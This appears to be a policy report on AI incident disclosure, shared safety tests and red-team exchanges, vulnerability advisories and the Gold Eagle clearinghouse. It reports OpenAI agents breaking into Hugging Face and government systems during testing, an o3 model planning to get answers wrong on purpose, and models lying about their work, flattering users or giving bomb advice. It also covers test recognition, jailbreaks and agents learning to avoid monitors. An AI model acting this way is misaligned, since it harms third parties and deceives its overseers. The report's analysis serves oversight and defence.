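Critics can argue that voluntary reporting failed. A victim exposed the Hugging Face attack, outside researchers exposed the wiki, and the press reported Google's incident before Google did. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July described a partnership with Hugging Face, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called it "a masterclass in branding and marketing". She said in The National (2026) that Hugging Face had found someone attacking its systems, and that the attacker turned out to be OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signals that OpenAI failed to act on.

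Defenders can reply that developers disclosed a good deal that nobody could have forced them to disclose. OpenAI published a detailed technical report on its failure, gave outside investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. In the autumn, it said it was spending over $500,000 a day searching old records for more incidents. Defenders can also argue that a company set on concealment would not have emailed Services Australia about the Medicare break-in, which Kwon agreed the agency might never have discovered otherwise.

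Reporting also got faster. When another OpenAI agent got into a New South Wales government system around the end of September, the company alerted the state within 48 hours, according to KBC. Both of the earlier delays had shrunk, from a combined 84 days to two. Kwon credited new monitoring that raises an alarm while a model is still running, and a new policy of telling those affected before OpenAI fully understands what happened.

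Both readings fit the facts, but the word "unprompted" in the second needs qualifying. OpenAI searched its old records because of the Hugging Face attack. It warned New South Wales a week after Australia's prime minister had publicly criticised the company, and days before Kwon had to appear before the inquiry. This is good evidence that a developer can report within two days, but weaker evidence that one would do so without such pressure. OpenAI itself does not seem to want to rely on developers doing so. Kwon told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations", and that OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard for its own voluntary reports.

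The dates also suggest that a centre should put effort into detection, because a legal safe harbour cannot help a developer report something it has not seen. In the two cases with a full set of dates, late detection was the longer delay. The search of old records supports this too. In late July, OpenAI (2026) reported finding "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's exposed credentials. By October it had contacted more than 100 organisations. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of event, but OpenAI evidently did not know in July how much there was to report.

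That conclusion could easily be too kind to the developers, because a table like the one above can include incidents that a company missed at first and found later, but not those it noticed and successfully kept quiet. The wiki is in the table only because outsiders happened to investigate.

A centre that took reports from both developers and victims could estimate how many incidents go unreported. Suppose that in one year developers reported 30 break-ins by their agents, victims independently reported 20, and 10 appeared on both lists. Developers would have reported half of the incidents known from victims. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the true total would be about 60, and the centre would know of 40 of them. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate would probably be too low, since both sides are more likely to notice a large attack, and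 the centre would have to exclude victims who learned of the break-in from the developer. Even a rough estimate would be better than the current record, which includes only incidents that someone chose to mention or happened to find.

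## Can tests and red-team findings be shared without losing their value?

A centre that relies on incident reports learns about a failure only after it happens. Shared tests and red-team findings could reveal the failure earlier, but sharing can also reduce their value. A test is of little use once developers have trained their models on its answers, and an attack method that the centre circulates to help defenders will also help any criminal who obtains it.

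### What a shared suite contains

A shared suite has four parts. The tasks are the questions or jobs that a model attempts. Its success is judged by scoring code, or by a person or another AI model following a written rubric. The harness is the software that presents the tasks, gives the model any tools it needs and records what it does. Reference results, such as human experts' scores, help readers judge whether a score of 10 per cent is poor or impressive.

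A centre would not have to write all of this itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes an open-source harness called Inspect, and Singapore's institute uses a similar one called Moonshot. Both include many public benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes.

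Two testers can get different scores from the same model and the same tasks, so a centre also needs rules for running the suite. NAAIMES recommends that testers always score answers in the same way, but allows them to vary prompts and settings. A prompt that suits one model may confuse another, and a tester who wants to know the worst a model could do has to find the prompt that best brings out its abilities. The centre would have to publish the settings it used for each model, or firms would suspect it had tried harder with some than with others.

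### What pooling buys

Suppose a model fails dangerously once in every 10,000 attempts at a certain kind of task. If it receives a million such requests a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. A developer that runs 5,000 trials before release has this chance of seeing at least one failure:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 39%

If five developers each run 5,000 comparable trials and pool the results, the exponent becomes 25,000 and the chance rises to about 92 per cent. This assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure, that trials are independent, and that testers notice every failure. The benefit shrinks quickly when these assumptions are wrong.

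| Situation | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| One developer, 5,000 trials | 39% |
| Five developers, 25,000 comparable trials | 92% |
| The same, but the graders miss half of all failures | 71% |
| The same, but the failure is ten times rarer in four of the five models | 50% |
| Five developers run the same 5,000 prompts and get the same answers | 39% |

Five developers will usually be testing five different models. If only Alder's model has the flaw, its rivals' 20,000 trials on their own models can't reveal it. The developers would do better to pool their tests as well as their results, so that each model is put through all 25,000 trials. Each firm would then need five times as much computing, and the tests would have to differ from one another. A centre would need some identical tasks, which are best for comparing models, and some varied ones, which are best for finding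 rare failures.

Grading is the other difficulty. In 25,000 trials, the testers should expect only two or three real failures. If an automatic grader wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers, it will add about 250 false alarms, and someone will have to read every flagged answer. Even if the trials produced no failures, the testers could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 8,300, with 95 per cent confidence.

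### What governments learned from testing together

The international network has run three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a proof of concept on a single model, in November 2024 (Singapore AISI, *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024)). The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025)).

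The third exercise tested agents. The network published its results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. Eight countries and the European Commission took part. The United States is a member of the network but is not listed as a participant.

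Singapore led one half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models worked as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as an email account. Some tasks were plainly criminal, and the agent passed by refusing. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The larger model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversations, the best pass rates were about 99 per cent.

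An agent could fail without behaving dangerously, by refusing an innocent task or using a tool incorrectly, and in English this happened in about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks. The low scores therefore don't mean that agents behaved dangerously more than half the time. The testers ran each task only once per model and language. With 156 tasks, a score of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so small differences between languages mean little.

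Two other AI models graded the agents' work, and people checked the grades. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two graders disagreed with the human checkers about 23 and 28 per cent of the time, usually because they were too lenient. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the graders classified the request as harmless. A centre that relied on automatic grading for a pooled search would therefore probably miss some failures.

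The UK led the other half of the exercise, which tested hacking. Two more models made ten attempts at each task in two public benchmarks, Intercode and Cybench. They succeeded about 68 and 57 per cent of the time on Intercode, and about 11 and 8 per cent on Cybench, which is much harder. The choice of benchmark affected the scores far more than the choice of model or any setting the testers changed. This is a strong argument for a shared suite, because if each developer chooses its own tests, differences between their published scores will mostly reflect the tests.

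Repeating the tasks was also useful. On about half of the Intercode tasks, a model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt could easily have been misleading.

The network withheld the names of the models, which made it harder for outsiders to check the results. For example, the testers varied each model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are. In the full report, Seah and colleagues found that higher temperatures hurt Model E and barely affected Model F, but the summary on UK AISI's website reverses the two models. Two separate analyses in the full report support its version, so the summary is probably wrong, but nobody outside the network can rerun the test to confirm this.

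In December 2025 the American centre, then called CAISI, hosted the network in San Diego to discuss automated testing, and it drafted its own guidance on benchmarks (NIST (2026)). The network built on that work and these exercises in the common guidance it completed in July 2026. But the American centre has stopped publishing its research, and the network's guidance leaves out red-teaming and most of the problems specific to testing agents. Agents caused the worst incidents of 2026. The network plans to give them particular attention next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

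### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, two rival developers came closer to a red-team exchange by running their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Both published their findings on 27 August. They used the ordinary developer interface, and each switched off some of the safety filters around its own models so that the tests could run.

OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. The Claude models were very good at keeping to their original instructions when a user tried to override them. When asked factual questions without being able to look anything up, they rarely made up answers but refused as many as 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI also ran 100 trials of each of 13 scenarios that tempted a model to break a rule or lie about its work, such as by claiming to have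 finished an impossible programming job. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did so least often.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly by having one of its own models play difficult users in long simulated conversations. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with serious crimes, giving advice on making bombs and planning terrorist attacks, often after a direct request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

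Both companies rightly warned against using the results to rank the models. Anthropic had built its harness for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with its unfamiliar tool-use format in about 6 per cent of conversations. OpenAI had designed almost all of its 13 scenarios to expose failures in its own smaller models. That should have favoured Claude, but OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

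OpenAI also found errors in its own grading. In one test, it disguised 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways each, and the Claude models scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. When staff read the answers, they concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. For example, when asked how a landlord could hide discrimination against tenants, Opus 4 explained how to comply with fair-housing law, and the grader marked this as a failure.

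OpenAI says Anthropic's findings from the exchange largely matched its own research priorities, so OpenAI may have learned little about its models' main weaknesses. It valued the unfamiliar scenarios more, including tests of whether a model would expose its user's wrongdoing to outsiders. Both companies also found flaws in their own tests that they might have missed if they had tested only their own models.

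Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's work, because they take a lot of organising and each side has to learn how to use the other's models. They think publishing test materials openly would reach more people. OpenAI, by contrast, wants more standard testing software and thinks the British and American institutes are especially useful for this. A centre that maintained shared testing software would remove much of the work that put Anthropic off.

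### What sharing does to a test

Publishing the tests, as Anthropic prefers, lets anyone use and criticise them, but it also puts the questions where developers collect training data. Test writers sometimes include a "canary string", a unique piece of text that helps reveal whether a model has trained on the file. The Canadian AI Safety Institute warns in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), that keeping public material out of training data is generally difficult. A developer can also use published tasks to generate thousands of similar ones for training, which a canary string would not reveal.

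Shared tasks may also be faulty, and then everyone who uses them makes the same mistake. OpenAI found both problems in February 2026 when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a popular public set of 500 programming tasks. According to The Decoder, leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions, so the models' apparent limits were partly due to faulty marking. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16 per cent of the whole set.

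The network had similar trouble with its hacking tests. According to UK AISI, the models ran into bugs in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the bugs may have made the models seem less capable than they were. Underestimating a model is the worse error in a test of dangerous skills, because it can make a dangerous model look safe.

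A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In the fraud exercise, Seah and colleagues found that the larger model seemed aware of the simulation on at least two English tasks and the smaller one on at least five, or about 1 and 3 per cent of 156 tasks. One agent created a fake identity for a Social Security number application and then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". The real figures could be higher, because the testers could count only cases in which a model revealed its suspicion, and the result is weak evidence about the stronger models of late 2026.

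Recognition matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI told o3 that its abilities were being tested, and led it to believe that a high score would cause it to lose some of them. The model's written reasoning included a plan to get several questions wrong on purpose. Because OpenAI had told o3 about the test, the example shows only what a model might do once it recognises a test, not whether it can recognise one unaided. A widely shared suite could make recognition easier, because its harness and style of task would become familiar. Realistic tools should make recognition less likely and also prevent errors. In the network's exercise, a simulated version of the code-hosting site GitHub didn't accept some search commands that work on the real one, and agents often followed the real site's conventions anyway.

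### Ways to protect the tests

Each way of protecting a test makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the test is any good.

| Remedy | What it mainly prevents | Cost in outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| Keep some tasks secret | Training on the answers | Outsiders can check the public tasks but must trust the hidden ones |
| The centre runs the tests | Developers choosing favourable settings or reporting only their best run | Outsiders can't repeat the test without the same access to the model |
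| Classify the benchmark | Leaks of tasks and of dangerous knowledge | Outsiders can check almost nothing |
| Replace the tasks regularly | Models becoming familiar with them | Scores from different years are hard to compare, but outsiders can inspect the retired tasks |

Testers can also use hidden tasks to check whether a model has trained on the public ones. If Alder's model gets 85 per cent of the public tasks right but only 70 per cent of equally difficult hidden ones, its training data probably included some of the answers. The centre would need many tasks to be sure. With 100 of each kind, a gap of 15 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but one of 10 points could be. The Canadian institute thinks testers must withhold a large proportion of a test set to reduce the problem substantially.

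Hidden tasks are also hard to keep secret. The centre has to send them to a model to use them, and if the model runs on Alder's computers, Alder's logs may record every question. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing has to protect both sides' secrets, and that current methods protect the testers' secrets especially poorly. The centre could ask Alder to delete the logs, but the deletion is difficult to verify. It could also run the model on its own computers, but it would then have to guard a copy of Alder's most valuable property against theft.

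Classified benchmarks are the most secret kind. Under the executive order of June 2026, American agencies are to share the results of their classified cyber tests with developers and researchers only "as appropriate" (Federal Register). Such secrecy is justified for tasks that contain working instructions for a weapon, but it is a poor choice for ordinary programming problems because it makes faults harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified only because it could read the tasks. If a classified benchmark had the same faults, few people could find them, and some of them would have written the benchmark themselves.

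A centre could get most of the protection with less secrecy by replacing some of its tasks every few months and publishing the retired ones. Outsiders could then find errors in the old tasks and judge how carefully the centre writes new ones, though their corrections would come too late for models already on the market. Keeping some hidden tasks from one version to the next would make scores easier to compare. The centre could also let a few vetted academics, who have no model to sell, confidentially inspect the tasks still in use.

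It could also publish more about its methods without revealing any tasks. The Canadian institute recommends describing how testers built and validated a secret dataset, with made-up examples where useful. It also recommends including a margin of error with nearly all results. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a likely accuracy of 74 to 89 per cent, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better.

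### Terms for a red-team exchange

Members of a red-team exchange must first agree on which models each may attack. In the 2025 exercise, both companies tested only models that were already on sale. A standing exchange would presumably include unreleased models, because flaws are easier to fix before launch, but then each attacker would learn about a rival's next product. An independent red team or the centre's own staff could test unreleased models instead and keep commercial details from the other members.

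The agreement should identify the models, accounts and dates it covers, and list the systems an attacking agent may reach. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation in July 2026, so a general promise to stay inside the test is not enough. Alder can authorise attacks on its own model but not on the cloud company that hosts it. Someone on duty also needs the power to stop the test at once. Independent researchers who join would need a safe harbour.

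Among the projects that Gekker and colleagues asked experts to score, specifications for top-tier AI security red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, although some of the authors sell such work.

A sensible division of ownership would let the red team keep its attack methods and the developer keep the full record of what its model did, with both free to use the conclusions. But the developer needs the attacks to repair its model, and can also use them to train the model to pass the next test. Suppose one developer's red team finds 100 prompts that defeat a rival's safeguards. It could share 70 and keep 30 to test the repaired model. If the model now resists the 70 but still fails on the 30, the rival has blocked particular prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

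The right to publish also needs a rule. OpenAI and Anthropic showed each other their results in advance to avoid serious misunderstandings, then published separately. A period for correcting errors is reasonable, but a veto would let a developer suppress the most important findings. Two firms about to report on each other also have a reason to soften their criticism. The centre could keep its own copy of the results so that the public does not depend entirely on two competitors being frank.

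Some results are too dangerous to publish in full. When Anthropic reported that GPT-4.1 had explained how to turn a disease agent into a weapon, it removed the five steps. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, proposes a more systematic approach for biology. The public would normally learn a test's purpose, general method, main findings and limits. Trusted researchers, agencies and other developers would also get detailed methods and most threat models, which describe how someone could cause harm. Specific weaknesses that an attacker could exploit would go only to those who need them to make decisions, such as the model's developer or a national security agency.

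These tiers would not quite work for Alder's prompting method. Other developers would normally learn that some model had a weakness, but not which model or how the attack worked, and that is too little for a safety team to check its own model. The centre would first have to find out which models share the flaw. It could then treat their developers as people who need the details.

Leaving a model's name out of a report can also reveal which model has a weakness. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that reports normally name the models tested, but omit the name of any model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. If a report named five of six well-known models, however, readers could infer the sixth. The centre could avoid this by withholding all the names until the developer has repaired the weakness.

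Some experts the Forum consulted want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. That seems right. If the claim is true, the test details reveal no working method of attack, and if the test was too easy, outsiders can point this out before anyone relies on the claim.

The Forum suggests that testers could share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Independent researchers usually ask to publish after 90 days. A year may be reasonable for a biological danger that is hard to fix, but it is too long for an ordinary jailbreak, because other people may well find the same method before businesses that use the model have been warned.

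## Do advisories lead to repairs?

Advisories only help if people act on them. Most of the evidence on how often they do comes from ordinary software, where security teams have published warnings about specific flaws for decades. In 2025 organisations completely fixed only about a quarter of the flaws that the US government had listed as already in use by attackers. Flaws in AI models will usually be harder to fix, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers, unlike the maker of a downloaded program, can change it for every customer at once.

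### From a report to a patched server

Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually reports it privately to its maintainers, who reproduce the problem and work out how much damage an attacker could do. An authorised organisation gives the flaw a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, so that everyone who discusses it knows they mean the same one. If other products contain the same code, the maintainers or a coordinator such as CERT/CC privately notify the makers of those products, who each prepare a patch. The maintainers then publish their patch with an advisory that lists the affected versions and explains what users should do. If CISA has evidence that attackers are using the flaw, it adds the flaw to its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which helps organisations decide what to fix first.

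An advisory can come long after the patch. In September 2025 a researcher reported that a bug in Bitcoin Core, the software that many Bitcoin nodes run, could stop miners from assembling new blocks. The developers released a fix two weeks later but did not describe the bug publicly until November 2026, after support for the last vulnerable version had ended, according to The Block's *Bitcoin Core discloses three patched security flaws, including high-severity mining bug* (2026). The delay gave users a year to update before attackers could read about the flaw. But it also gave users less reason to hurry, and attackers might still have found the flaw by comparing the old code with the new.

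A published fix can take weeks to reach users. In autumn 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw in Linux that attackers could trigger over a network without logging in, and the company said its Claude model had written an attack that took full control of some servers. The core Linux developers released a four-line fix in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for their users, still listed their versions as vulnerable. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that a scan found about 2.1 million servers reachable through the networking feature involved, and that strangers already seemed to be searching for the flaw. A warning was useful even before the patch arrived, because administrators could protect themselves by turning the feature off and restarting the services that used it.

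### How many flaws get fixed

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, expects about 66,000 new CVEs in 2026. In June, it raised its forecast from 59,427, according to the *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)* (2026) from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. The 2025 total was 48,185, a record at the time.

The new forecast is only about 11 per cent higher than 59,427, though some accounts make the gap sound larger. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) puts the volume more than 46 per cent above the original forecast, but Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) measured that gap against an original total of 43,757. Gamblin, one of the forecasters, says that software did not suddenly become less secure and attributes almost all of the overshoot to two organisations that had greatly scaled up their activity. According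 to Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026), the share of flaws rated critical has roughly halved, so the number of critical flaws is growing more slowly than the total, if at all.

Organisations are nevertheless falling behind on the flaws that matter most. Verizon's 2026 breach report examined how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws in CISA's catalogue. They fully fixed 26 per cent in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, and the median time to patch a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43, CyberScoop reported. (The median presumably leaves out flaws that nobody finished patching.) The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion anonymised records for the analysis, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). Qualys sells vulnerability-management tools, but the size of the dataset makes the trend hard to dismiss.

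Organisations may be fixing a smaller share of flaws mainly because their capacity for repairs has not grown. The median organisation had 11 of the catalogue's flaws to patch in the earlier year and about 50 per cent more in 2025, according to CyberScoop and SecurityWeek. An organisation that fixed 38 per cent of 11 flaws and then 26 per cent of 16 would have fixed about four each time. This estimate is rough because it applies overall percentages to the median organisation. But the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* also argues that warnings are multiplying while the capacity to act on them stays the same. Backlogs have forced some programmes that pay for bug reports to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

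Verizon's figures cannot show how many repairs CISA's catalogue caused, because nobody knows how many of the same flaws organisations would have fixed without it. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to patch, but its directives generally don't bind private companies. In March 2026 the security company Mandiant said that patches came an average of seven days after working attacks, so even an organisation that patched on the day of release could have been too late.

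### How Gold Eagle works

Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse required by the June executive order, is meant to handle the growing number of flaws that AI tools find in ordinary software. It does not cover flaws in AI models.

Cybersecurity Dive wrote at the launch that anyone can submit a report. AI software helps check whether the flaw is real, remove duplicates and identify the most urgent reports. Reports that meet the standard for coordinated disclosure become cases in a system called VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Researchers, coordinators and the makers of affected products can work on a case there in private before they publish. According to Mondaq, people who find flaws by traditional means should still report them directly to VINCE, and victims of an attack in progress should use the existing incident channels.

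Carnegie Mellon University hosted VINCE when Gold Eagle began. On 17 September, CISA replaced it with VINCE-NT, which the agency hosts and manages itself, according to *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026). The new system has clearer forms and automates more of the work of publishing advisories.

A single AI search can create a lot of work for such a system. In October OpenAI used an unreleased model to search Linux for bugs for about ten days. Hackaday reports that the model found 2,300 possible bugs, reproduced 1,700 of them and wrote 948 working attacks that turn an ordinary user's access into full control, for about $1.2 million. During the same ten days, other contributors patched more than 100 flaws of this kind and discussed about 300 more in public. Several teams were evidently searching the same code, which leads to duplicates.

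The White House (2026) said in July that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and ranking reports. As of early December, there appears to be no public official count of the reports it has received or the repairs that followed. Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting head of vulnerability management, said on 28 October that the platform was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk. Reviewing 200,000 cases at an hour each would occupy about 110 people for a year, so the automatic sorting has to do most of that work.

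Gazlay said that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored" and that agencies should concentrate on systems that face the internet and flaws that attackers are known to use. That is sensible advice for teams that can fix only a few flaws. But he also described how his staff used an advanced AI model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only interrupt a service, into one that let an attacker run commands. A clearinghouse that sets a flaw aside as minor may have to look at it again when better models appear.

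### What the specialists doubted

A month after the launch, several specialists told Cybersecurity Dive that they doubted Gold Eagle would achieve much. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, said that CERT/CC had too few analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. A spokesman for the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC said automation and AI would analyse and prioritise the reports before analysts saw them. That would shorten the queue, but a person may still have to persuade an overworked volunteer to fix the code.

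The critics also thought the government was duplicating private work. The Linux Foundation, the security company Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat had started similar schemes within a few months. Alex Stamos, security chief of Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code, said the government had no need to step in and should instead restore CISA's staff and partnerships. CISA replied that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts. Gold Eagle also cannot stop outsiders from searching the same code, because coordination, as Moussouris put it, "only works on the people inside the tent". The White House would not say who was taking part (Gold, CNN, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*), though the water sector's ISAC has since told its members that it is (WaterISAC, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*).

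Moussouris objected to the Treasury's leadership as well, because researchers and software makers have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and CISA. CISA replied in a fact sheet that it was helping to run the clearinghouse. Its takeover of VINCE in September gives it a larger role, but moves the platform away from the university team that many researchers know. Moussouris also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. CISA says VINCE-NT is more secure than the old system, but outsiders have little means of testing this.

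Moussouris's most damaging criticism is that finding flaws was never the main problem. *Gold Eagle*, published by her company, Luta Security, cites Anthropic's public record of the bugs its models have found. It gives two conflicting figures, 97 and 27, for how many of nearly 1,600 valid reports had led to a patch, so the share is at most about 6 per cent. Moussouris sells help with this kind of process, and Chainguard's chief executive, another of the specialists, runs one of the rival schemes. But the Verizon figures support her, since they also show more warnings without more repairs.

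The specialists were more positive about advisories. Several thought the government could usefully tell software makers which flaws to repair first, because it knows what hostile states and criminal gangs are trying to break into. It could also help operators of old industrial machines that can't be patched to reduce the risk in other ways. Before the programme changes anything, Moussouris wants it to start recording how many flaws are repaired, how quickly, and how often they return, because without that baseline nobody will be able to tell whether Gold Eagle helped.

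### Why a model flaw is harder to repair

In the Linux case, a programmer could point to the code that released a piece of memory too early. A language model's behaviour instead depends on billions of numbers that training adjusted together, and developers have no reliable way to find the ones that produce a bad answer and change only those.

Developers repair a model indirectly. They can add a rule to the instructions the model receives before each conversation, but users can often get around such rules. They can put a filter in front of the model, but it may miss a reworded attack and block some innocent questions. They can also train the model further on examples of the attack. The model may then resist those examples but still fail on slightly different ones, or become too reluctant to discuss harmless subjects that resemble them.

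If Alder's repair cut the success rate of its prompting method from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, someone who could make 100 independent attempts would still have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The centre therefore needs a numerical definition of "fixed". If it chose fewer than one success in 1,000 attempts, its testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to be 95 per cent confident that the repair met that standard. They would have to repeat the test for each new version, because later training can undo a repair.

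Ubuntu and Red Hat were vulnerable because they had both copied the same Linux code, and they could both adopt the same four-line repair. Two AI developers, by contrast, may share a flaw because they trained on similar data or used similar methods. With no common code to correct, each has to devise its own repair, and one may finish months before the other. If the faster developer announces what it fixed, attackers may learn what to try on the other's model. A customer who has trained a private version of either model may need another repair.

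When the developer runs the model itself, it can deploy a repair to every user overnight. Customers don't have to install anything, which largely eliminates the 43 days that organisations take to patch software. The centre can also check the repair by trying the attack again, whereas Verizon needed records from thousands of organisations to learn who had patched.

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can publish a better version but cannot change or recall the old copies. Old copies of ordinary software also survive, but their owners usually want the patch because the flaw exposes them to attack. Someone who downloads a model to get help with a crime will prefer the version that does not refuse. An advisory can still help honest users deal with flaws that endanger them, such as a hidden trigger in the model or a weakness to commands planted in a web page. It will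 do much less about flaws that mainly endanger other people, and the centre would have to weigh how much a public warning would help those who want the old version.

Agents add a further problem. Participants in NIST's May workshop pointed out that an agent can use many tools and connected services, so disconnecting one computer may not contain it, ExecutiveGov reports. According to MeriTalk, NIST's report on the workshop warns that response procedures designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI.

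### An advisory for Alder's method

The best advisories are specific enough for a plant manager to tell whether the warning applies to her and what to do about it. In August 2026, for example, the NSA and other agencies warned that attackers were probing Siemens S7 controllers, which run industrial equipment, with AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. They advised operators to install patches, take the devices off the internet where possible, tighten access and watch for suspicious activity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026).

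The centre could write about Alder's prompting method in the same way. Suppose its tests show that the method also works on models from three other imaginary developers, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, and that Dogwood's model has open weights. When the agreed delay ends, the centre might publish this:

| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Problem | A way of wording requests can make these models give dangerous instructions that they should refuse. An attacker needs only ordinary access. |
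| Affected | Alder 4, Birch Pro and Cedar 2 in versions released before 1 March. All copies of Dogwood Open 1, including versions that customers have trained further. |
| Test results | On Alder 4, the method worked in 40 of 200 attempts before the repair and 2 of 200 after it. An annex gives results for the other models. |
| Other effects | In 500 attempts, the method did not expose other users' data or make an agent exceed its permissions. We cannot rule out either. |
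| What to do | Move to the repaired version. If the public can use your system, check answers with a separate filter and limit anonymous access. Replace Dogwood Open 1 with version 2. |
| What does not help | Telling the model to refuse such requests. We tried this, and it made little difference. |
| Warning signs | One account rewords a refused request many times. Verified security teams can ask us for more detail. |
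| Next update | We will test again in 30 days and after each new release. |

The test results show customers that a repaired system is not necessarily safe. With 2 successes in 200 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 3.6 per cent. The note that adding an instruction does not help is important because this is the easiest response, and many companies would otherwise try it first and stop there.

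A hospital that uses Alder 4 only to summarise notes for its own doctors might only confirm that it has the new version. It would care most about whether the method exposes patients' data. A company with a public chatbot has more work to do. The centre should therefore describe the conditions that make the flaw dangerous and let each reader decide how urgent it is. Moussouris makes the same point about software, arguing that no central body can rank repairs in one order that suits a hospital, a bank and a federal agency.

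### The October guidance as an advisory

The nearest thing to a government advisory on misbehaving agents is the guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. They wrote it for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, particularly on long tasks with little human supervision, though it can also apply to companies that deploy such agents. It contains ten practices in five stages, which National Law Review sets out:

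| Stage | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get staff and procedures ready. | Give an agent only the access its task needs |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. | Plant decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence. 6. Stop the activity. | Pause similar agents as well as the one that misbehaved |
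| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting. | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
| Report | 8. Tell those affected. 9. Notify government. 10. Inform the public. | Share timelines and transcripts with the victim's security team |

Practices 3 and 7 address two mistakes OpenAI made before the Hugging Face attack: it ran its hacking evaluations without a monitor it already had, and it restarted them too soon. The advice is concrete enough for an engineer to use, but it came three months after the attack, when the other developers could already have read OpenAI's own account.

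The agencies also recommend "training-safe recovery", the closest the guidance comes to advice on repairing a model. If an agent breaks its limits during training, the developer should not recover in a way that reinforces the behaviour or makes it harder to detect. For example, a developer might penalise the agent whenever a monitor catches it. The training could then favour agents that stay within their limits, but it could also favour agents that avoid the monitor, a risk that software patches do not carry.

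The agencies ask developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target. Developers should meet their legal duties first and then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA's security centre. The reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, since other laboratories would most want to know this. Developers should also tell the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

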